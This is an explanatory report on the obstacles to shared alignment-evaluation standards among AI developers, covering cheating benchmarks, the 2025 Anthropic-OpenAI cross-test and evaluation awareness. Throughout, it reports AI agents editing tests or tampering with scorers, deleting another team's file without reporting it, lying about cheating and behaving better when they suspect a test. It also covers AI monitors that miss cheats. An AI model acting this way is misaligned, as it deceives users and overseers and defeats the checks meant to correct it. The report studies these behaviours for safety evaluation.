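# Social and institutional obstacles to shared alignment evaluation standards among AI developers

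## What alignment evaluation standards are and how a test becomes one

An alignment evaluation is a test of whether an AI model tends to act as its developers and users intend, including when it could gain by not doing so. Typical targets are deception, cheating and attempts to gain unauthorized access. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests on their own models. Government institutes, academics and security firms run others. An evaluation standard is a written, shared rule for running, scoring, reporting or checking a test. Alignment evaluations have few such rules. Each developer picks its own tests and reports the results in its own way, so readers can seldom compare results between companies.

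### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the tester gives it as much help as possible. An alignment evaluation measures propensity, which is how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. For example, a user might ask a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to fix a bug so that the program passes the user's automated tests. The agent could repair the program, or it could edit the test that fails. Researchers call this second kind of behavior reward hacking, because the agent satisfies the check but defeats its purpose. A capability evaluation would measure whether the agent can do either of these things, while an alignment evaluation would measure how often it edits the test.

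The two quantities behave differently as measurements. In the usual statistical model of test-taking, the chance that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply a rising curve by a falling one to describe a propensity:

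P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Success is now likely only while θ is in a band between b_l and b_u. They illustrate this with risk aversion. Offered $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a reckless model takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the $10, and both do worse on average than a model that takes the even chance. Deference to the tests, the trait underlying cheating, probably has a band too, even though the ideal rate of cheating is zero, because an agent that ignored its tests altogether would write worse code.

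Capability scores are also a poor guide to propensity, so propensity has to be measured directly. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency to choose harmful actions with their ranking on LMArena, a widely used measure of general ability, and found the two largely unrelated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar result in hacking exercises, where every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability rose. By contrast, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that more capable models generally cheated more on one set of coding tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

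### The coding agent, part by part

Zhong and colleagues built their evaluation around almost the same situation as the one above. They took existing coding tasks and altered the automated tests to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require the function to report that 7 is not prime. The agent is told to put the instructions first, so it can pass the altered tests only by cheating.

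The result is a single percentage that depends on several choices. The rates for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, show how much each choice can affect it.

| Choice | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | One wrong expected value | 2.9% on short problems, 76% on multi-file projects |
| How the tests were altered | Multi-file projects | 76% with one wrong value, 54% with contradictory tests |
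| Wording of the prompt | Short problems, contradictory tests | 92% with loose wording, 1% with the strictest |
| Wording of the prompt | Multi-file projects, contradictory tests | 66% with looser wording, 54% with strict |
| Option to stop and call a human | Multi-file projects, contradictory tests | 54% without it, 9% with it |

The scenario is the task and the temptation in it. GPT-5's rate was about 26 times higher on multi-file projects than on short problems, but the projects ran in a setup with several tools and the short problems in a bare one, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference. A standard would specify the type of task and how it is spoiled. It would also need some check on realism, because a model that recognizes a contrived scenario as a test (evaluation awareness) may behave differently.

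The harness is the software, tools and instructions through which the tester runs the model. The prompts ranged from the loosest, which told the agent to pass all the tests, to the strictest, which told it to stop and report any flawed test. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to scores on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks, so someone measuring capability would have had no reason to prefer one. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that cheating also depended on the prompt in newer models. Across 22 of them on hacking tasks, sterner instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under a sterner prompt. Other parts of the harness also matter. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, successful cheating fell almost to zero. When they let agents resubmit after a failure, the average cheating rate on multi-file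 projects rose from 33% to 38%.

Capability testers can avoid this problem by trying many setups and reporting the best result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do. Propensity testers have no best setup to look for, since 92% and 1% are both accurate descriptions of GPT-5. A standard therefore has to specify the prompt, or preferably several prompts with a separate rate for each.

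The more times a test is run, the less noise there is in the result. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and caught GPT-5.4 cheating in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. If those runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of about three percentage points either way, so the 2.7-point gap could be noise. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the real margin is probably wider. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own safety tests, has a similar problem because it averages cheating rates over only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. A standard would set a minimum number of runs and require the interval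 to be reported with the rate.

The test also needs a grader to decide which runs count as cheating. The impossible-task design makes grading simple, because any run that passes must have cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) also simplifies grading, by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. AISI instead has a second AI model read the record of each run, and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor misses cases, possibly many. When Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors on known cheats, the monitors caught 86–89% on short problems but only 42–65% on multi-file projects. The definition of cheating matters just as much. On projects whose tests contained one wrong expected value, Claude models mostly edited the test file, while OpenAI's mostly wrote code to recognise the test and return the expected answer. A grader that looked only for edited test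 files would therefore undercount cheating by OpenAI's models.

The last step is to report a rate, which can vary widely with the choice of denominator. In the baseline condition, Kouremetis found that models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. So cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs, or 37% of all passes. Both figures are correct, and a company could report either. The impossible-task rate counts only cheating that succeeds, whereas AISI also counts failed attempts.

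### Four kinds of standard

Fixing all those choices would produce a **test-method standard**. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to one backed by several governments. It covers, among other things, repeated trials, checks of AI graders against human judgement, and the separation of data for tuning prompts from data for the final score. However, it is mostly about capability and excludes both propensity evaluations and tests of agents, so the coding agent is out of scope on both counts.

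A **reporting standard** governs what a developer has to disclose and in what form. Developers mostly report their tests in a system card (some call it a model card), which usually comes out with the model. The contents of these cards vary. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a similar document for one of Meta's coding models, gives results from several tests of biological knowledge and one test of propensity, on honesty. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported near-perfect pass rates on a set of hacking tasks without an audit for cheating, as Kouremetis points out. A reporting standard could require that audit, along with the exact prompt and the number of runs, even if every company kept using its own tests.

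**Company-process standards** cover when a developer tests, who sees the results and what happens next. The main documents are safety frameworks, in which developers set out which risks they test for and how they will respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research group that tests frontier models, compares twelve of them. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Only three, from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control among the risks they cover. A model that could build a weapon fits this structure easily, but it is less clear where a model that edits its tests 9% of the time belongs, or what a company should do on learning of it.

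A **compliance-checking standard** specifies how an outsider verifies that a company did what it reported. An audit of the coding-agent test would need the full logs, the prompt, the grader's decisions and some assurance that the model in the report is the model on sale. It would also need a rule about discarded runs, because a company could run the test under four prompts and publish only the most favorable result without saying anything false.

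A company can meet one kind of standard and fail another. For example, it could run the coding-agent test perfectly without publishing the results, or publish them in full and release the model regardless of what they were.

### Benchmarks and laws

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, though people often use the word interchangeably with "standard". The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body of frontier developers, describes benchmark evaluations as replicable and comparable across models. The impossible coding tasks can fairly be called replicable, since their code is public. But their results are comparable only if everyone uses the same prompt and harness, and people who download the code are free to change both. A standard is a rule that would require everyone to use the same ones.

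A standard can also last longer than the benchmark it started with. Published test items leak into the training data of new models, which is why Gray Swan keeps its items private. A standard could specify how to make impossible tasks and let evaluators create new ones each year.

The state enforces laws, unlike standards, but a law can require testing without specifying a test. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but in the passage that METR quotes, the developer defines its own thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, to which they "may" add propensities. A regulator could fully enforce both provisions and still receive cheating rates that cannot be compared.

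### From proposal to adoption

A test becomes a standard by gaining the consent of more and more people. Very few need to consent at first, because researchers can publish a test without anyone's permission unless they work for a developer, in which case they need their employer's.

In a pilot, a developer or a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests the developer's models) runs the test on current models to find out what it costs and where it fails. Third-party evaluators can do much of this alone once a model is released, but they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or to read a model's private reasoning. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and left both out of its analysis of reasoning.

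Agreement among several developers is harder. Rivals have to accept the same prompt, harness and grader, even though some will score worse than they would have with their own method. Researchers have to be satisfied that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is named for; otherwise a company with a bad score has good grounds to reject it. Developers may reach agreement through an industry group or a formal standards body, but the result can easily be too general to help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* drew on interviews and workshops with experts from the Forum's member firms. It warns that small changes of wording can shift results and recommends several kinds of prompt for each task, but it doesn't prescribe the wording. Two companies could therefore follow that advice in good faith and publish very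 different rates for the same model.

Adopting a standard means routinely using it in decisions about models, not just endorsing it in public. This depends on the consent of the managers who decide on releases, since they must be willing to let a bad result delay a product. Customers can press them by refusing to buy without a result, and governments can require one. Outside verification also requires developers to open non-public records to evaluators, who must be willing and able to judge them. Governments and customers must then accept the evaluator's verdict in place of the company's word.

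A good test that one developer runs on every model it releases is still effectively a pilot. The developer can reword the prompt between releases or drop the test after an embarrassing score, and its results can't be compared with other companies' results. An outside evaluator working alone also has this comparison problem. The Next Web reports that AISI caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in 12.6% of runs, and Gray Swan puts the rate for the later GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. The tasks and scoring changed along with the model, so it is unclear how much of this elevenfold drop is a real improvement.

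Safety frameworks went from a proposal to a legal requirement in California in less than three years. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company pilot began that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and California had written the practice into law. The frameworks still differed substantially. All twelve addressed accountability, though METR includes intentions to set up internal and external oversight under that heading.

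Tests for cheating have reached the pilot stage. Evaluators have run several designs on dozens of models, but the test designers do not share a definition of cheating. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy sorts safety evaluations by objective into tests of maximum capability, tests of safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human user do harm. It has no separate category for cheating tests.

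## Disagreement over what an alignment test should measure

When a developer tests hacking skill, the result depends on whether the model got into the target computer. For an alignment test, someone has to decide in advance what the model should do. Several frontier developers have written their own answers in a model specification, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave and guides their training. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Two companies can therefore accept the same hacking test and still disagree about whether an act in an alignment test was a failure.

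Research fellows at Anthropic, working with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The fellows also found contradictions and ambiguities in the specification they examined. Such inconsistency within a company is a worse problem for a shared standard than disagreement between rivals, because the company may have no settled position to negotiate from.

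### Reporting a user's wrongdoing

Suppose an agent with an email tool is sorting a company's files and finds that its user has been falsifying safety records. Should it write to the regulator?

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits a model from adopting the enforcement of laws or morality as its own goal, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, gives Claude almost the same instruction for different reasons. It asks Claude to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes would have serious consequences. But it allows that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle after Claude has exhausted other options.

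A shared test could score the email as a failure by both companies' standards, but scoring what the agent does instead is harder. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to object openly and decline to take part, so an agent that noticed the fraud and quietly carried on would do poorly by that measure. A rule against playing the enforcer does not, by itself, penalize silence. The words "for now" also matter, because if Anthropic later decides that Claude's judgment has improved, the same email could pass at Anthropic and fail at OpenAI, and the shared test's scoring would need to change.

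### Refusing to answer instead of guessing

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to admit when they don't know something. In its 2024 first draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. In its constitution, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty but warns that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. Test designers need more than a ranking, because they must decide how many unanswered questions are as bad as one wrong answer.

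That number can decide which model wins. Let s be the share of questions a model answers and p the share of those answers that are right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, the average score is

s · [p − λ(1 − p)]

Suppose a cautious model answers 30% of the questions on a test and a bold one answers 95%, and both are right in 40% of the answers they give. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer carries no penalty, the cautious model averages 0.12 points per question and the bold one 0.38. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the averages are −0.06 and −0.19, which puts the cautious model ahead. The ranking reverses when the penalty λ passes p/(1 − p), where p is the share of given answers that are right. Here that threshold is about 0.67.

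The 40% is invented, but OpenAI (2025) reported a similar situation after testing Anthropic's models on factual questions. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions. On one of the test sets, OpenAI's models nearly always attempted an answer, and o3 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers as both Claude models. The choice of penalty would therefore largely have decided which company looked better.

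Evaluators may disagree about how to score some refusals. When asked where a well-known Indian YouTuber got married, Claude Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds, while Claude Opus 4 named the venue and received credit. An evaluator who put privacy first would have given the credit to Sonnet 4 instead.

### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

Those results come from the first major attempt by two frontier developers to test each other. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and in August they published the findings together. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public programming interface, mostly with reasoning switched on. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Both companies relaxed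 some safeguards outside the models that would have blocked the tests.

The companies chose rather different things to test. OpenAI's tests fell into four groups:

- obeying the developer's instructions over the user's when they conflict
- resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden material out of a model
- avoiding hallucination, meaning invented facts
- avoiding scheming, which covers lying, deliberate underperformance and reward hacking

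According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic looked for flattery of the user, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. That list does not include hallucination, which was one of OpenAI's four groups of tests. Anthropic had dedicated tests for whistleblowing, while OpenAI described whistleblowing, "Spirituality & Gratitude", and "Bizarre Behavior" as specialized domains.

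| Tester | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| OpenAI | Developer's instructions against a persistent user | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Reasoning models robust; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker |
| OpenAI | Facts about real people, without web access | Claude models made few errors but refused often; o3 gave over twice as many fully correct answers, with more errors |
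| OpenAI | 13 scheming scenarios, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 lowest; almost no difference between the companies |
| Anthropic | Cooperation with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than comparable Claude models |
| Anthropic | Simulated scenarios overall | o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most dimensions |

Anthropic concluded overall in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that no model was egregiously misaligned, though all the results came from simulations. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) noted that the misuse Anthropic recorded included detailed instructions for making drugs.

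OpenAI declined to make exact comparisons because it had different access to the two companies' models and knew its own far better. This difference affected the tests. Human testers had found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on the others. The prompts were aimed at OpenAI's own models, so they may have missed attacks that would have worked on Claude. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research had developed most of the scheming scenarios in a similar way, against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Tests developed this way would tend to favor Claude.

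The jailbreak scores were biased against the Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading the transcripts, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the gap to the automatic grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as failures. In one case, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria and a reminder of what fair-housing law requires, and the grader marked the answer as a failure. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with the Claude models. A shared test is seriously flawed if its grader favors one company's style of refusal, and OpenAI found this flaw only by reading the answers.

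Differences in how the products work were another obstacle. OpenAI's models accept a separate message from the developer, which ranks above anything the user writes. In a test where users tried to talk a math tutor into giving away the answers, this message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison. That was fairer to Anthropic, but it meant testing OpenAI's models without a protection that real customers could use.

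OpenAI concluded that the tests were fairly easy to run and would be easier to repeat with more standardization. Anthropic said it aimed to "establish production-ready best practices". It has since released Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source tool that uses AI agents to build test environments for other models. Rivals can run Petri without asking Anthropic, but developers who share the tool could still disagree about which behaviors to look for and how to score them.

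Anthropic has also tried a different kind of measurement. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger from all the company's deployed models together. They judged the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR reviewed their argument. Such a judgment covers the company's precautions as well as the model. Apollo Research argues for this wider view in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model. Someone persuaded by this argument could think that the 2025 exercise measured the wrong thing, since some of the safeguards were relaxed.

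### A common test without an agreement

An outside evaluator can test models without waiting for developers to agree on what to measure. Gray Swan writes its own scenarios and tests each new release on them, and in December 2026 it published cheating rates for 20 models.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
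| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

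Differences between developers' specifications can't explain much of the variation in this table. It is hard to imagine a developer approving of scorer tampering in its specification, and Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A developer with a bad score can't reasonably reply that it has different values, as it might on a test of whistleblowing or refusals.

It would have better grounds for objecting if people took the cheating rate as a measure of alignment in general. Models rank differently on another Gray Swan test, which measures whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test. Cheating is also a small part of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents,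 and an AI classifier labeled 6.0% of them as reward hacking. It labeled 43.4% as overeagerness (roughly, doing more than the user asked) and 17.2% as destructive actions. These complaints are unverified, and users can't report cheating they never noticed, so the true share of cheating may be higher. Gray Swan counts the agent that deleted the other team's file as cheating, but this collection would probably count it as destructive.

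A model's behavior can also depend on who else is working on the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% of them cheated, and even after an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% did. Given a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. The rate at which a model cheats alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team, and a standard would have to specify which of the two to measure.

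### Does the test measure what it is named for?

These are questions of construct validity. In its July 2026 best-practice guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, measure its components separately, and justify their choice of tasks and metrics. Evaluators should also ask whether test results will hold in real use (external validity).

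OpenAI's half of the 2025 exchange includes a test that fails this standard. A developer had told the model to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described what looked like a life-threatening allergic reaction. Every model dropped the verse and gave plain medical advice. Under the test's rules, they all failed because they had disobeyed the developer. But passing would have required a worse response, and OpenAI rightly called the results successes for alignment.

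Tests for cheating can go wrong in less visible ways. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which an OpenAI model, Astra, plays a strong chess program and learns that it is being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed it. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five attempts.

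Five attempts are a small sample, but the contrast with 20 out of 20 is too sharp to be luck. The cause is less certain. The definition may have cleared up an honest misunderstanding, or it may have worked as a sterner instruction, which reduces cheating in most models anyway. Evaluators would also disagree about the original 20 games. The AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. If nothing in the rules forbade the engine, Astra's use of it could be acceptable under that definition. Under Gray Swan's broader wording, it would count as cheating because using an engine defeats the purpose of a chess test.

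Astra's use of the engine and its silence about that use are separate behaviors, so the network's advice to measure components separately applies here. According to The Next Web, most of the models that the British institute caught cheating would not admit it when asked. A single cheating rate does not distinguish models that admit taking a shortcut from those that lie about it.

Another check on construct validity is whether two tests of the same trait rank models in the same way. Gray Swan reports the same figure, 4.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The intervals on Gray Swan's figures are wide enough to hide a real difference, so the results may not contradict each other. But a buyer who saw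 only one of these results would compare the models differently depending on which one it was.

People also want these scores to tell them how models would behave in more serious situations. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the argument that such cheating is a sign of larger problems. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives this argument some support because, as Faisal reports, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misalignment. That finding concerns how a habit spreads during training and gives no way to convert a cheating rate into a level of danger in a power station or a bank.

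### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness adds to the problem, because a model might behave well only when it expects to be checked. In the 2025 exercise, Claude Opus 4 was deciding whether to make a promise to a supervisor when it reasoned that this "might be a test of decision-making under pressure". In the same exercise, o3 was given an impossible programming task and concluded that the task was probably a honeypot, a situation set up to tempt it, and that it must not cheat.

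Newer models may be more likely to act on suspicions that they are being tested. On one honeypot task, peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line therefore widened the gap between the two models from 23 to 46 percentage points.

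The damage to a comparison is easy to put in a formula. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, r₁ its cheating rate in those runs and r₀ its rate in the rest:

observed rate = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

Developers and users mostly want to know r₀, the rate of misbehavior when the model doesn't recognize the test. Suppose recognizing a test has the same effect on Fable 5.2 as being told about it, so r₁, the rate when it does recognize the test, is 7%. Then r₀ is the observed 34% if the model never recognized the honeypot unaided, but about 46% if it recognized the honeypot in 30% of runs. Two models with the same observed rate could therefore differ widely in r₀, and the one better at recognizing tests would be more dangerous.

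The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have hinted at what the task was for, much like Hoang's definition. Still, other evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 is less honest than its low honeypot scores imply. It cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and in some honeypot runs it misdescribed its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader's verdict of cheating was a bug.

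A developer therefore has legitimate reasons not to agree to a shared test for cheating. Its model might score badly because it misread an ambiguous prompt, or because a rival's model is better at detecting tests. The same problems could also raise the model's score, but the developer would be less likely to object in that case.

### The case for a flawed common test

A common test would still be useful despite these problems, because its errors mostly make models look better than they are. If models behave better when they recognize a test, the true cheating rate is at least as high as the observed one. Test awareness therefore can't explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, but it might partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is as low as 0.8%. This makes an imperfect cheating test much better at identifying bad models than at confirming that a model is good. Developers could accept a duty to investigate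 any high score and still refuse to use the scores to rank models. They would first have to fix the ambiguous prompts, which can raise the measured rate.

Sharing a test also helps reveal its faults. OpenAI discovered how badly its grader handled tactful refusals when it applied the grader to models that refuse that way. It also valued Anthropic's stranger scenarios because they checked its models in situations its own tests didn't cover. A company that waits until its test is perfect before sharing it misses these corrections.

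Researchers can also use a common test as a target for improving models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, note that public benchmarks already measure many failures, including deception and flattery. They had AI systems devise training methods against several such benchmarks at once, and the best methods significantly reduced all ten of the failures they targeted. This is useful, but it makes the benchmarks less suitable for comparing companies, because once developers train against a benchmark, a better score may reflect better behavior or just familiarity with that kind of question. Comparisons would have to use different, private items.

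A shared test could most easily start with acts that every developer already condemns, such as altering a scorer or lying about having done so. It could leave out whistleblowing and how heavily to penalize refusals until developers' specifications converge. Efroni's planted loopholes suit this narrower aim because they don't require anyone to trust a human or AI judge, but they can only catch the kinds of cheating that their designer thought of.

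Governments have not yet taken even this step together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves propensity tests out of its guidance, though it calls them important and may cover them in future publications. Some of its existing advice would apply directly to these tests, above all that evaluators should always score different models' outputs by the same criteria.

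## Testing habits in research and product releases

Even if the developers agreed on a shared test for tampering with a scorer, it would have to compete for attention with the new tests that researchers constantly publish and with each company's existing routine for testing its models before release. These habits are hard to change partly because most of them make sense for the people who have them.

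### Why researchers make so many tests

Publishing a new benchmark brings a researcher a paper, citations and perhaps a mention in product launches, while repairing an old one, or rerunning it to check the published scores, usually brings much less. Researchers therefore publish benchmarks faster than anyone maintains them. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) lists basic questions that have "no shared answer yet", including who maintains a benchmark, who pays for the computing and how often to rerun it on new models. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, found uneven maintenance and recommends treating upkeep as part of a benchmark's quality.

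Machine learning researchers used to worry about relying on too few datasets, nearly the opposite of today's problem. In 2021, Koch and colleagues found that research was converging on a small set of datasets, often borrowed from other tasks and supplied by a few powerful institutions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how a dominant benchmark favors methods that happen to suit its quirks, while having several benchmarks lets researchers pick the ones where their own models do best.

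A field can concentrate on a few benchmarks and still scatter the rest of its testing across many others. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counted 401 benchmarks in 152 papers on AI models for satellite imagery and similar data. Researchers had run each benchmark an average of 2.6 times. A few were very popular, but more than a third of the papers used none of the top ten.

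*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) offers a possible explanation, based on a simulation. Evaluators arrive one at a time, and each either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one, preferring those with many citations and avoiding overused ones. An index of concentration is 1 if everyone uses the same benchmark and 0.2 if five benchmarks are used equally. It fell below 0.2 once about one arrival in 10,000 published a new benchmark. Heavier penalties for overuse made much less difference. The model is deliberately crude, so the one in 10,000 figure is not meant literally, but the result suggests that a field can lose its common tests even if nobody rejects them.

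People who build safety benchmarks don't seem to rely on them either. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), benchmark developers said they had no feedback on whether anyone used their published tests. For their own safety evaluations, they used red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks, which one of them had often found "quite lacking". Interviews can't establish how common this is, but product teams have little reason to adopt a kind of test that its makers avoid.

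### Why developers skip tests or don't report them

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 release reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail developers gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The average was 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. This comparison is probably a little unfair to developers, because a paper on bias is written specifically to study bias, while a release report covers many topics and can easily leave one out.

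The decline in reporting over time is harder to explain away. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for the most recent model in the study. Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though developers had already shown they could do it.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Other reasons were more innocent, such as a lack of good methods and too few research staff.

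The study had a small sample of ten people and covered social-impact tests, not alignment tests. Developers probably have a stronger business case for alignment tests that measure something customers notice. An agent that deletes another team's file is a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to measure that kind of cheating. The developer has much less reason to publish how often the model deceives its overseers in a contrived scenario, since a high rate would be embarrassing and few customers ask for the number.

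### A release, step by step

A company usually tests its models in software, called a harness, that it built or adapted for them. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* shows how much the harness can affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, o3-mini solved 61% with OpenAI's internal tools and 39% with a public harness called Agentless. The two runs used slightly different versions of the model, but that is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap. An older model, o1, scored 48% with Agentless, so the choice of harness decided which model came first. OpenAI also cited o3-mini's performance on this test when it rated the model's autonomy risk as Medium.

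An outside test comes with its own harness, the software that runs a model through the tasks. A company can use that harness, in which its model may do worse than usual, or rebuild the test in its own software, which takes time and may change the result. Anthropic faced this choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex for the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in the harness Anthropic used for Claude and 64.7% in OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed both scores and put the higher one in its main results table.

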